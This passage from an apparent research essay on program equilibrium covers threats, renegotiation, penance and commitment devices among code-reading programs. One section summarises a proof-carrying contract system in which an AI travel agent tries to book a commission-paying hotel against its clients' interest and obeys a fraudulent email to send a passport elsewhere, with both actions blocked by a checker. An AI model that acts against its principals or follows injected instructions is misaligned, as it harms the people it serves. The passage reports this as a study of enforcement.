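The smallest sufficient sanction can enforce only full mutual cooperation, because each player must get at least 2 and the two payoffs never add up to more than 4. Any harsher sanction also allows unequal agreements, but none that is better for both players.

Harsh threats can also enforce outcomes that are bad for everyone. The online post *hell is game theory folk theorems*, by jessicata, describes 100 prisoners who each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it to be as low as possible. Yet it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose 99, because if anyone sets a lower number, everyone chooses 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round, and then it rises to 100.

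Programs could produce this outcome in a single round. Suppose all 100 prisoners submit a program that chooses 99 if all the others have the same source code and 100 if any of them doesn't. If one prisoner instead submits a program that always chooses 30, the other 99 dials go to 100, and the temperature is 99.3 instead of 99. Nobody therefore has a reason to deviate, so the punishment is never carried out and harms no one. But the threat's only effect is to keep everyone in the heat, since the best outcome, 30 degrees, needs no threat. If the dials stopped at 40, the hottest such equilibrium would be 39.9 degrees.

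One objection from readers of the post was that the equilibrium is weak, because a prisoner who always chose 99 and never joined in a punishment would do just as well as the others. This objection fails in a program game, where submitting a program without the punishment clause sets off the punishment, because its text is different.

A better objection is that two prisoners could lower the temperature by deviating together. If both choose 30 while the others punish them, the temperature is 98.6, below the equilibrium's 99. A reply titled *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* likewise argues that the 99-degree equilibrium isn't robust. It would take three prisoners to improve on an equilibrium of 98 degrees, and 51 to improve on one of 65.

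Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't determine which of these outcomes to expect. Rasmusen (1992) makes a similar point about repeated play in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. Under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can follow any pattern of actions for a finite number of rounds as part of some subgame perfect equilibrium, even if the pattern gives someone less than the minimax payoff in some rounds. Anyone who predicts a particular equilibrium therefore has to explain why the players would choose it over the others.

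## Does a threat survive if programs can be rewritten?

The threats described so far work because each program runs exactly as its owner submitted it. If owners can still change the code, they may want to withdraw a threat once it has failed to deter, and an opponent who expects this has less reason to fear it. Economists first studied this problem in repeated games, where players can talk between rounds.

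### When both sides would rather forget

In a set of lecture notes, Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives the example of a game that two players play twice:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both playing B is an equilibrium, and so is both playing C. Both playing A is not, because either player could gain a point by switching to B. With two rounds, the players can sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second if nobody has deviated and C if somebody has. Without discounting, a player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7 and a player who deviates gets 5 + 1 = 6.

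Now suppose the players can talk again before the second round. If one of them has deviated, they can both get 3 by playing B or 1 by playing C, so both prefer to agree on B. The deviator then gets 5 + 3 = 8, and the agreement to play A in the first round fails. They play B in both rounds instead and get 6 each, one point less than if they couldn't talk again.

The grim trigger has the same weakness. After one defection, both players get 0 in every later round, although they could earn 2 a round by resuming cooperation. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) expect the victim to suggest overlooking the defection. They argue that players who believe they can sustain cooperation won't give it up just because one of them once cheated.

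Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria that the players would have no joint reason to abandon. A continuation of an equilibrium is the play it prescribes from some point onwards, given what has happened so far. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it has no continuation that both players strictly prefer to another of its continuations. The grim trigger is not weakly renegotiation-proof, because both players prefer the continuation in which nobody has defected to the one in which somebody has. Bernheim and Ray (1989) arrived at the same idea independently in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

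Constant defection passes, since all its continuations are the same. The test rules out using bad equilibria as threats to sustain better ones, but it doesn't rule out the bad equilibria themselves. Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, which requires that no continuation be worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this standard.

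### Penance

Cooperation can be renegotiation-proof in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, journal version 1989). Farrell had at first thought that only constant defection was. In van Damme's equilibrium, the punishment benefits the victim. After a defection, the offender does penance by cooperating while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the offender defects instead, the penance is due again in the next round.

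With the payoffs used here, one round of penance is enough. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, and −1 instead of 2 in the next. The gain is 1 point now and the loss is 3 points a round later, so defecting doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1/3.

An offender who refuses to do penance gets 0 now instead of −1, but then has to do penance in the next round, getting −1 instead of 2. Refusing again gains 1 now and loses 3 later, so the same condition applies. The victim would reject a proposal to skip the penance, because the victim gets 3 during the penance and would get only 2 by forgiving the offender at once.

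*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) points out that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma any harder to sustain. The threshold is the same as for the grim trigger.

Threats do not survive in every game. Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreement if each player can be punished without hurting the other. The punishment must hold the offender below the agreed payoff, however well the offender responds, and give the victim at least the agreed payoff. In a variant of stone, scissors, paper, the winner gets 1, and a player who loses or ties gets 0. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning. But whatever mixture of moves the victim plays, the offender can win at least as often as the victim does. No punishment can therefore hurt the offender without also hurting the victim,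 and the players are left with the one-round equilibrium, in which they choose at random and average 1/3.

Some games fall in between, and renegotiation rules out only the more unequal agreements. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a monopoly's profits instead of competing. For an agreement to survive renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of the total if the firms choose how much to produce, or almost a third if they choose prices.

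### When the code changes

Programs in a program game play only one round, but their owners may still be able to rewrite them. How this affects a threat depends on when the owners can do so.

If owners can edit their programs only until the programs read each other, threats still work, because each program responds to the final text. If the entrant's program stays out only when it reads "fight" in the incumbent's program, the incumbent has no reason to change that instruction. But the incumbent loses the advantage of committing first. Suppose it publishes "fight" but can still edit it, and the entrant then submits an unchangeable program that always enters. The incumbent does best to switch to accommodating, and gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got with an unchangeable threat.

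In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, Merzoni (2008) finds that early rewriting is similarly harmless when the owners of two competing firms hire managers. The managers' contracts keep their strategic value if the owners can renegotiate them only before the terms become common knowledge. More outcomes also become possible, including the one that maximises the firms' joint profit.

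Rewriting a program after the other has read it is much more damaging. The owner of a CliqueBot could let the comparison succeed and then replace "cooperate" with "defect". This deviation is undetectable, and if both owners can make such changes, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is impossible. In the entry game, the incumbent would replace "fight" with "accommodate" once the entrant was in, so an entrant that expected this would ignore the threat.

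Owners might also want to rewrite their programs together. When a CliqueBot meets a constant defector, both owners are about to get 0 and would rather have 2. But promising each other to switch both programs to cooperation wouldn't work, because each owner would gain by leaving their own program on "defect". They would need two new programs that read each other. So CliqueBot's punishment can survive a conversation between the owners, as long as they can't make a new binding agreement. The incumbent's threat of a price war doesn't survive even without a conversation, because the incumbent gains by withdrawing it.

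A third possibility is to write the revision into the code in advance, as a clause that replaces a bad outcome with a better one. The other player can anticipate this clause like any other part of the program, so any deterrence comes from the outcome the clause produces, not from the punishment it replaces.

### Delegates with renegotiable contracts

Contracts with human delegates raise similar questions, which economists have studied since the 1980s. A player can try to make a threat credible by signing a contract with a third party, if the contract changes what the player will want to do later. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) shows that a contract the opponent can't see doesn't serve as a commitment when everyone knows that the player and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating a delegate. When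 these conditions don't hold, as Katz thinks is typical, terms that deal with incentives and risk may commit the delegate as a side effect.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) illustrates a further difficulty, renegotiation, with a bargaining game. Player 1 makes an offer worth either 1 or 3 to player 2, who gets nothing by rejecting it. Player 2 would accept either offer, so player 1 makes the low one.

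Suppose player 2 first signs a contract to pay a third party 1 whenever player 2 accepts an offer. Accepting the low offer now leaves player 2 with 0, the same as rejecting it, so player 2 is willing to reject it. Accepting the high offer leaves player 2 with 2. Player 1 therefore makes the high offer, and player 2 gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have got without the contract.

But if player 1 makes the low offer anyway, player 2 and the third party both get nothing from a rejection. If they cut the fee to 1/2 and player 2 accepts, they get 1/2 each. The third party agrees to the cut if it can see the offer. Player 1 can foresee this, so the contract has no effect. More generally, when the parties can renegotiate freely, such contracts can support only the subgame perfect outcomes of the original game.

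The threat can survive if the third party can't see which offer player 1 made. Player 2 would also like to pay a lower fee after a high offer, when agreeing would cost the third party half of a fee it was about to receive. If the third party believes the offer was high, it refuses the cut. Player 2 then can't escape the contract after a low offer, so player 1 doesn't make one.

Such ignorance doesn't help in every game. In what Gerratana and Koçkesen call the sequential battle of the sexes, player 2 wants to threaten to take the same action whatever player 1 does. The third party would then receive the same fee in either case, so it can safely accept a new contract that pays it slightly more if player 2 switches to the other action and no less otherwise. The threat therefore fails.

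Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe earlier work in which private information protects a contract from renegotiation. In Mathias Dewatripont's 1988 model, an incumbent signs a contract with a labour union to deter an entrant. The incumbent later learns something about its own payoffs that the union doesn't know. This makes renegotiation harder, so the contract can deter entry even though the two may revise it. Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard studied public contracts that the parties can revise in secret. Whether such contracts still commit anyone depends on how the players' actions affect one another.

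In all these cases the threat survives only if somebody refuses to change the contract. But an owner who can edit a program needs nobody's consent to change it, so a published program may be a weaker commitment than a contract with a delegate, unless something prevents the owner from editing it.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, write the renegotiation into the programs. They focus on what happens when players submit incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to both players' programs that never leaves either player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. For instance, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, in which each side's chance of winning equals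 its chance of winning the war.

Each player takes the program they would have submitted anyway, called the default, and adds a renegotiation function. This function assigns to every outcome of the base game another outcome that is at least as good for both players. The complete program works as follows:

```
if other_program is also a renegotiation program:
    D = the outcome if both default programs play each other
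    if both renegotiation functions replace D with the same outcome:
        play my part of that outcome
    else:
        play my part of D
else:
    play what my default program plays against other_program
```

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Each player has beliefs about what the other will submit, which may be wrong, and chooses the best program given those beliefs. Under one main assumption, adding a renegotiation function to the default never lowers a player's expected payoff. There are three cases to check:

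- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the player's own program plays its default. By assumption, the other program responds as it would have done to the default alone, so the payoff is the same.
- If both programs renegotiate but their functions choose different outcomes, both play their defaults. By assumption, the payoff is again the same.
- If the functions choose the same outcome, it is at least as good for both players as the default outcome.

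DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a player who is indifferent will presumably choose to renegotiate, since it creates more opportunities to coordinate.

CliqueBot is an exception to the assumption that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a player would respond differently to a renegotiation program that treats them exactly as its default would. Suppose an owner uses CliqueBot as the default, adds a renegotiation function, and plays against an ordinary CliqueBot. The default part cooperates because the opponent's text matches its own, but the ordinary CliqueBot defects because the added function makes the owner's text different. The owner gets −1 instead of the 2 they would have got without the addition.

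A player might also protect a threat by punishing willingness to renegotiate. In a repeated game, the players could agree that anyone who proposes to forget an offence will do worse from then on and the player who rejects the proposal will do better, so that nobody would want to propose it.

Another reason the result doesn't settle whether threats survive is that it only covers whether renegotiation is worth adding when a player's beliefs about what the other will submit are held fixed. Deterrence works by influencing what the other player submits. A player who adds a clause that spares offenders may lose nothing against any given program, yet face more offenders.

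### Forgiveness or penance

How much deterrence remains depends on what the clause puts in place of the punishment. Suppose the agreed program has CliqueBot as its default and a renegotiation function for cases of mutual defection. One player, the offender, keeps the function but changes the default to constant defection. The defaults would then defect against each other, and the payoffs depend on the function:

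| Mutual defection becomes | Offender gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (no renegotiation) | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual cooperation with probability 1/3; otherwise the offender cooperates alone | 0 | 8/3 |

If the function restores mutual cooperation, the offender gets 2, the same as for complying. So the offender loses nothing by deviating, and gains on average if there is any chance that the other program will fail to detect the deviation and cooperate. If that chance is e, the offender averages 3e + 2(1 − e) = 2 + e.

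The lottery preserves the whole deterrent. The offender gets 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0, the same as under mutual defection and 2 points less than it would get by complying. The victim gets 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 8/3 instead of 0. The programs don't need shared randomness, because the offender's program always cooperates and only the victim's has to randomise.

This is a one-round version of van Damme's penance. More generally, let x be the probability of mutual cooperation in the lottery. The offender then gets 3x − 1 and the victim gets 3 − x. Replacing x with the discount factor δ gives their average payoffs per round in the repeated game, counted from the start of a one-round penance. If x is below 1/3, the offender would do better under mutual defection, so the lottery no longer qualifies as a renegotiation. At any x below 1, the offender still loses by deviating.

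A victim can therefore be quite lenient. If one deviation in ten goes unnoticed, the offender averages 0.3 + 0.9(3x − 1), which is no more than 2 if x is at most about 0.96.

Penance has drawbacks too. With x at 1/3, the victim gets 8/3, more than the 2 it would have got if nobody had offended, so an owner would profit from a program that mistook innocent opponents for offenders.

The programs also have to agree on who the offender is. In a repeated game, the record of past moves shows who defected first, but when two programs differ by a single space, each may treat the other as the offender. Their renegotiation functions then choose opposite outcomes, and both go back to mutual defection.

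In the entry game, the choice of replacement matters even more. Suppose both programs contain a clause that applies when the entrant comes in and the incumbent would fight. If the clause replaces the price war with peaceful entry, the entrant gets 2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so the threat no longer deters it. If the clause makes the entrant withdraw, the entrant gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. Both firms do better than in a price war, but the entrant gains nothing by challenging the incumbent.

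### A lower bound on payoffs

The two firms would disagree about which of these clauses to use. If the incumbent's function replaces the price war with withdrawal and the entrant's replaces it with peaceful entry, the functions don't match and the price war goes ahead. Renegotiation then fails for the same reason the original programs did.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both players. They show that, under assumptions like the earlier one, players have no reason to accept less than their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

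In the entry game, peaceful entry gives each firm 2, while staying out gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 4. The efficient outcomes are these two and any lottery between them. The minimum payoff across the efficient outcomes is therefore 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. Suppose the firms would otherwise fight a price war and get −1 each.

The incumbent can add to its set every outcome that gives the entrant exactly 0 and the incumbent at least 2. The entrant can add every outcome that gives the incumbent exactly 2 and the entrant at least 0. The two sets now share one outcome, which gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2. Neither firm has offered more than the other's minimum, so neither has weakened its own demand for a better deal. A firm can also make its set depend on the other's program, so that it adds these outcomes only where it would otherwise do worse.

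This works only if the other player doesn't respond to the additions by withholding offers it would otherwise have made. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, because the additions never give the other player a better outcome to hold out for.

The result can still be wasteful. The firms need a joint lottery to give the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2. In this lottery, the entrant stays out half the time, enters peacefully a sixth of the time and faces a price war the remaining third. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in general no higher minimum is possible. The players may end up barely above the minimum even if their programs renegotiate many times and improve the outcome each time, because each player concedes only a little, believing the other will eventually concede almost everything.

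With this minimum, an entrant that defies the incumbent's threat gets at least 0, the same as if it had stayed out, so it loses nothing by entering. The incumbent gets at least 2, the same as if it had accommodated, so it loses nothing by threatening. The theorem takes the players' beliefs as given, which leaves open whether this protection would encourage both firms to make tougher demands.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum has no effect. The outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects is efficient, because any change that helped the cooperator would hurt the defector. The minimum is therefore the lone cooperator's payoff of −1, which is lower than the payoff from mutual defection.

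### Making code hard to change

Owners who want their threats to last need a way to give up control of their code. An ordinary contract is of limited use for this, because the parties can agree to change it, and courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid changes. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) quotes Justice Cardozo's 1919 ruling: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

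Attar and colleagues avoid this with a contract that makes proposing a change costly. In their main example, an employer can't observe how hard a worker works, so the worker's pay depends on results. Once the work is done, both would prefer to replace the uncertain pay with a fixed sum, but a worker who expects this has less reason to work hard. Under their contract, the worker can privately report such a proposal. A coin toss that only the worker sees then makes the original terms either better or worse for the worker, who accepts the proposal only if they have become worse. The employer can't tell whether the original terms have improved or worsened, and proposing a change becomes too expensive to be worthwhile.

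Here the contract punishes a player for trying to renegotiate, while DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players won't be punished for trying. Attar and colleagues wrote a working version as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. It keeps the worker's report and the coin toss secret during the renegotiation and reveals them when payment is due.

Smart contracts can also make threats hard to withdraw because, as Landis and Schwartzbach explain, whoever deploys one no longer controls its execution. But the owner also can't call off a punishment triggered by a mistake, so any forgiveness has to be in the code from the start.

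Programs that run elsewhere can be protected by special hardware called a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that shields a program even from the operating system. Through a procedure called remote attestation, it can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This addresses a problem that *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) raises for program equilibrium: an owner may modify code after the other side has inspected it. The protection is imperfect, and the paper cites attacks that extract information from such environments, for example by observing how a program uses memory.

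Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, fix a contract and check each of an AI agent's actions against it, instead of freezing the agent's whole program. The two parties write the contract in a formal language. A system called the Airlock controls the agent's access to the outside world. For each action, such as making a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

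In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but nobody has rated the hotel, so the agent can't prove the booking is allowed. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, which rules it out. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, and the Airlock blocks this as well. When the agent has made the bookings and the visa has come through, it proves the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

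Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious or changes its plans, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's code. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Before signing, they can use remote attestation to verify which version of the Airlock is running. The system also covers actions in the outside world, such as making bookings and sending documents, whereas a smart contract binds only what happens on a blockchain.

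Such a contract could in principle include a retaliation clause. A firm might bind its agent not to share data with any agent whose own contract lacks a matching promise. The agent could then rewrite its strategy repeatedly, and the clause would still bind it. A threat to do something costly, such as start a price war, would be harder to express, because an agent can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. The contract would have to make the Airlock act on its own, as it does when refunding the fee after a deadline. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed the system for one agent under one contract, whereas a program game would need two contracts that refer to each other.

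## Is punishment ever carried out in equilibrium?

Once a player can no longer change or stop their program, it will carry out its threat whenever the other program triggers it. But a player who expects the threat has good reason not to trigger it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs in equilibrium provably never punish each other if the players don't randomise, reading is free and nobody has private information. Punishment can occur when one of these conditions fails, or when the players are wrong about each other and so aren't in equilibrium.

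### A proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that all programs are deterministic, that each player picks a single program, and that both could submit DefectBot, which always defects. A retaliation clause is satisfiable if the other player could submit at least one program that avoids the punishment and gets cooperation instead. Under these assumptions, the computer never carries out the punishment in a satisfiable clause in equilibrium.

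1. One program cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator's owner gets −1 and could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so this is not an equilibrium.
2. Both programs cooperate. Neither has punished the other.
3. Both programs defect, and each owner gets 0. Suppose player 2's program would have cooperated with some program q that player 1 could submit. By switching to q, player 1 would get 2 if q cooperates and 3 if it defects. Both are better than 0, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, then, each program must defect against everything the other player could submit.

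The programs left in the third case behave exactly like DefectBot, however complicated their source code. Their defections don't punish anything, because the other player couldn't have prevented them by choosing a different program.

When two deterministic programs punish each other, at least one owner could have done better by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots whose source code differs by a space defect against each other and get 0 each, but either owner could have got 2 by copying the other's text. PrudentBot and GuardianBot also defect against each other, and either owner could have got 2 by submitting FairBot.

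The proof works only if a player can meet the other program's condition for avoiding punishment. Suppose two players submit CliqueBots in different programming languages, and each player's machine can produce programs only in that player's language. Each CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and neither player can submit a copy of the other's program. Both programs defect, and neither player can get the other's program to cooperate, so this is an equilibrium in which both programs carry out their punishments.

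In the entry game, no equilibrium in which each firm picks a single program ends in a price war, because a price war leaves the entrant with −1 and it can always get 0 by staying out.

### When players randomise over programs

The third step of the proof fails if player 1 doesn't know which program player 2 will submit. A program that would avoid punishment from one possible opponent may do badly against another. OBot, from the eight-program collection of Duclaux and colleagues, provides a simple example. It runs the other program against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and against DefectBot:

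```
if other_program cooperates with CooperateBot
and other_program cooperates with DefectBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose each player submits DefectBot with probability 2/3 and OBot with probability 1/3. OBot defects against DefectBot because DefectBot would defect against CooperateBot. It also defects against another OBot because that OBot would defect against DefectBot. Every game therefore ends in mutual defection, and OBot's punishment clause is triggered every time OBot plays.

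The clause is satisfiable, since OBot would cooperate with CooperateBot. But a player who switched to CooperateBot would get 2 from OBot and −1 from DefectBot, which averages

1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

That is no better than the 0 they already get, and none of the other programs in the collection does better either.

A program written for the purpose could upset the equilibrium. If it cooperated with CooperateBot and DefectBot and defected against everything else, OBot would cooperate with it and it would get 3 instead of 2. The equilibrium would then survive only if OBot's share were at most 1/4. At that level, no deterministic program can upset it. Any program that OBot cooperates with must cooperate with DefectBot, so it loses a point in three games out of four and gains at most 3 points in the fourth.

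### Three programs that keep each other in check

Duclaux and colleagues found that the equilibria of their collection fall into three groups. In one, both programs always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third consists of a single equilibrium in which players submit CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and a program called EBot with probability 1/6. EBot also decides by running the other program against test opponents:

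```
if other_program cooperates with DefectBot:
    defect
else if other_program cooperates with CooperateBot:
    cooperate
else if other_program cooperates with MirrorBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

MirrorBot plays whatever the other program would play against MirrorBot. It is unrelated to Howard's MIRROR, which compares texts. EBot needs this last test, against MirrorBot, to cooperate with copies of itself, because it defects against both DefectBot and CooperateBot.

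The payoffs to the program in each row are as follows:

| | CooperateBot (1/2) | OBot (1/3) | EBot (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3/2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3/2 |
| EBot | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3/2 |

All three programs average 3/2, and none of the other five averages more, so nobody has a reason to switch. Both programs cooperate when CooperateBot meets itself or OBot, and when EBot meets itself. The total probability of mutual cooperation is

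1/4 + 1/3 + 1/36 = 11/18.

At least one program defects in the remaining 7/18 of games, for three different reasons:

- EBot defects against CooperateBot in 1/6 of games. CooperateBot is about to cooperate and would never harm anyone, and EBot gets 3 instead of 2. This is exploitation.
- OBot defects against EBot in 1/9 of games. EBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot has found that EBot would defect against CooperateBot. This is retaliation on behalf of a third party, although OBot also gains a point by it.
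- Two OBots defect against each other in another 1/9 of games. Each has found that the other would defect against DefectBot. Each OBot's clause therefore punishes the other for having a retaliation clause of its own.

If OBot cooperated with EBot instead of retaliating, EBot would average 2.5 and everyone would want to submit it. The retaliation lowers EBot's average to exactly what the others get, so no one gains by switching to EBot or away from it.

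No program can avoid punishment from both OBot and EBot, because OBot defects against any program that would defect against DefectBot, and EBot defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot. Their standards contradict each other, much as PrudentBot's and GuardianBot's do, and in this case punishment continues in equilibrium as a result.

This equilibrium depends on which programs are available. The special-purpose program described above, which cooperates only with CooperateBot and DefectBot, would get 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from OBot and 0 from EBot, for an average of 2, so players would switch to it. Even with only the original eight programs, none of the evolving populations Duclaux and colleagues simulated settled at this equilibrium.

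### When checking costs money

In the standard program game, reading the other program is free, but in an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can pay $7,000 to test Bobble's AI before trusting it with her savings. She tests with probability 5/6, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time, so Alice catches Bobble cheating and walks away in about 5.8% of cases, and Bobble gets away with cheating in about 1.2%.

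Both still do much better under this arrangement than if Alice always walked away, which would leave them with nothing. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

Cheaper tests make punishment rarer, because Bobble cheats less while Alice tests just as often. If the test costs $1,000, she catches a cheat in less than 1% of cases. At $20,000, the highest price at which they can still do business, she catches a cheat in one-sixth of cases. The frequency of punishment approaches zero as the price does, as the proof for free reading suggests.

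Alice loses nothing by punishing a cheating AI, since it would take her savings if she stayed. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has run the test always does what is best for them at that point. This rules out threats the player would rather not carry out, which Kovařík and colleagues consider a limitation of their model.

The limitation matters when the AI can randomise. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot either splits a $40,000 profit equally with her or steals the money. For $2,000, she can learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do this time. If she finds that it cooperates 99% of the time, she will still lend, because she expects to earn more than by walking away. Bob can therefore keep lowering the probability until it reaches 5/6, where she only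 breaks even on average from lending. She would then never recover the $2,000, so she doesn't buy the test, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

Alice could prevent this if she could commit, before Bob chose a robot, to buying the test and refusing any robot that might steal. Carrying out that threat against a robot that cooperates 99% of the time would hurt her, but Bob would have no reason to submit such a robot.

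Without such a commitment, it helps if Alice can trust Bob partially, in a way that the robot can't detect. Suppose that under partial trust, each of them earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it doesn't. She will then trust a robot fully only if it cooperates at least 15/17 of the time, or about 88%. With these figures, Bob has a 92% chance of submitting a robot that just meets this standard and an 8% chance of submitting one that always steals. Alice tests the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially, so she catches a robot that always steals in about 2.5% of all cases. The other robot steals 12% of the time, but she never punishes it because full trust is as good for her as partial trust.

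### Price wars that punish nobody

In repeated games, punishment can be necessary even if nobody ever cheats. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether the price fell because a member secretly produced more or because demand was weak. If the price falls low enough, the firms compete for a while before they go back to colluding.

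In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so the firms can infer that any low price resulted from weak demand. They still have to start a price war, because if they didn't respond to low prices, each firm would have a reason to cheat.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show how much this costs. Suppose two players can't see each other's moves, but after each round both see a signal that is either good or bad. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.6 if one of them defects. After a bad signal they stop cooperating for long enough to reduce each player's expected later earnings by K points. Defecting brings 1 extra point now and raises the probability of this loss by 0.5, so it doesn't pay if

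0.5K ≥ 1, or equivalently K ≥ 2.

Two honest players then lose 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points per round to price wars triggered by bad luck, and average 1.8 instead of 2. Being more patient doesn't help them, because the loss depends only on how well the signal distinguishes cheating from bad luck. In general, if the signal is bad with probability a under cooperation and b after a defection, the smallest possible loss in such a scheme is a/(b − a).

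A program that reads the other's source code in effect has a perfect signal, with a = 0 and b = 1, so the loss is zero. If its trigger sometimes goes off by mistake, it will, like the cartel, sometimes punish when no one has cheated.

### When strength is secret

Source code may not contain everything that matters. A country's program might show that the country will fight if it gets too little of a disputed territory, but not how strong its army is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses such a war as its main example. One country, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of the territory. If the responder refuses, they fight for all of it, and the war harms both. The proposer can't tell whether the responder is strong or weak.

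To see why they may end up fighting, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A strong responder wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to a strong responder and 0.2 to a weak one, so these are the smallest offers they accept. Suppose also that one responder in four is strong. If the proposer offers 0.6, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the responder is weak and gets 0.2 from the war when the responder is strong, an average of

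3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The proposer therefore makes the low offer, and a strong responder carries out its threat. The proposer has no mistaken beliefs. It knows the chance of war is one in four and prefers to take the risk.

Binding commitments alone can't solve this. If every responder, weak or strong, submitted a program that fights any offer below 0.6, the proposer would do better to fight every time, for an average payoff of 0.5, than to offer 0.6 and keep 0.4.

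Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, shows exactly which payoffs are possible when players have private information and can make conditional commitments. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, every player must get at least what the others could hold them to, judged by what that player knows. The payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning no player can gain by acting as if their private information were different.

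In the example, these conditions make some war unavoidable. If war never happened, weak and strong responders would have to get the same share, because otherwise the weak would pretend to be strong. A strong responder needs at least 0.6, but the proposer needs at least 0.5, its average payoff from fighting.

The two sides can reduce fighting by making it risky to claim to be strong. Suppose a responder that makes this claim faces war with probability w and gets 0.6 if there is no war. A weak responder gets 0.2 from war, so lying would give it 0.6(1 − w) + 0.2w, or 0.6 − 0.4w, and it must get at least that much for telling the truth. The proposer then averages 0.4 + 0.25w, so a strong responder must go to war at least 40% of the time for the proposer to get the required 0.5. The war makes the strong responder's claim believable because a weak responder would lose more by fighting.

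### Showing strength only to those who will not abuse it

If a strong responder could prove its strength, the two countries could divide the territory according to their chances of winning, 0.7 to 0.3. Each would keep the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting. One might expect strong countries to volunteer such proof. Any country that stayed silent would then look weak, and in many models this is enough to reveal every country's strength.

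DiGiovanni and Clifton give another reason for the responder to stay silent. The responder has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would find it. The proposer could then launch a sneak attack there. Without an inspection, the proposer wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong responder may therefore prefer a war to an inspection.

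Their solution is a device that discloses private information only to another device that is part of the agreement. It combines two rules:

```
for each other player:
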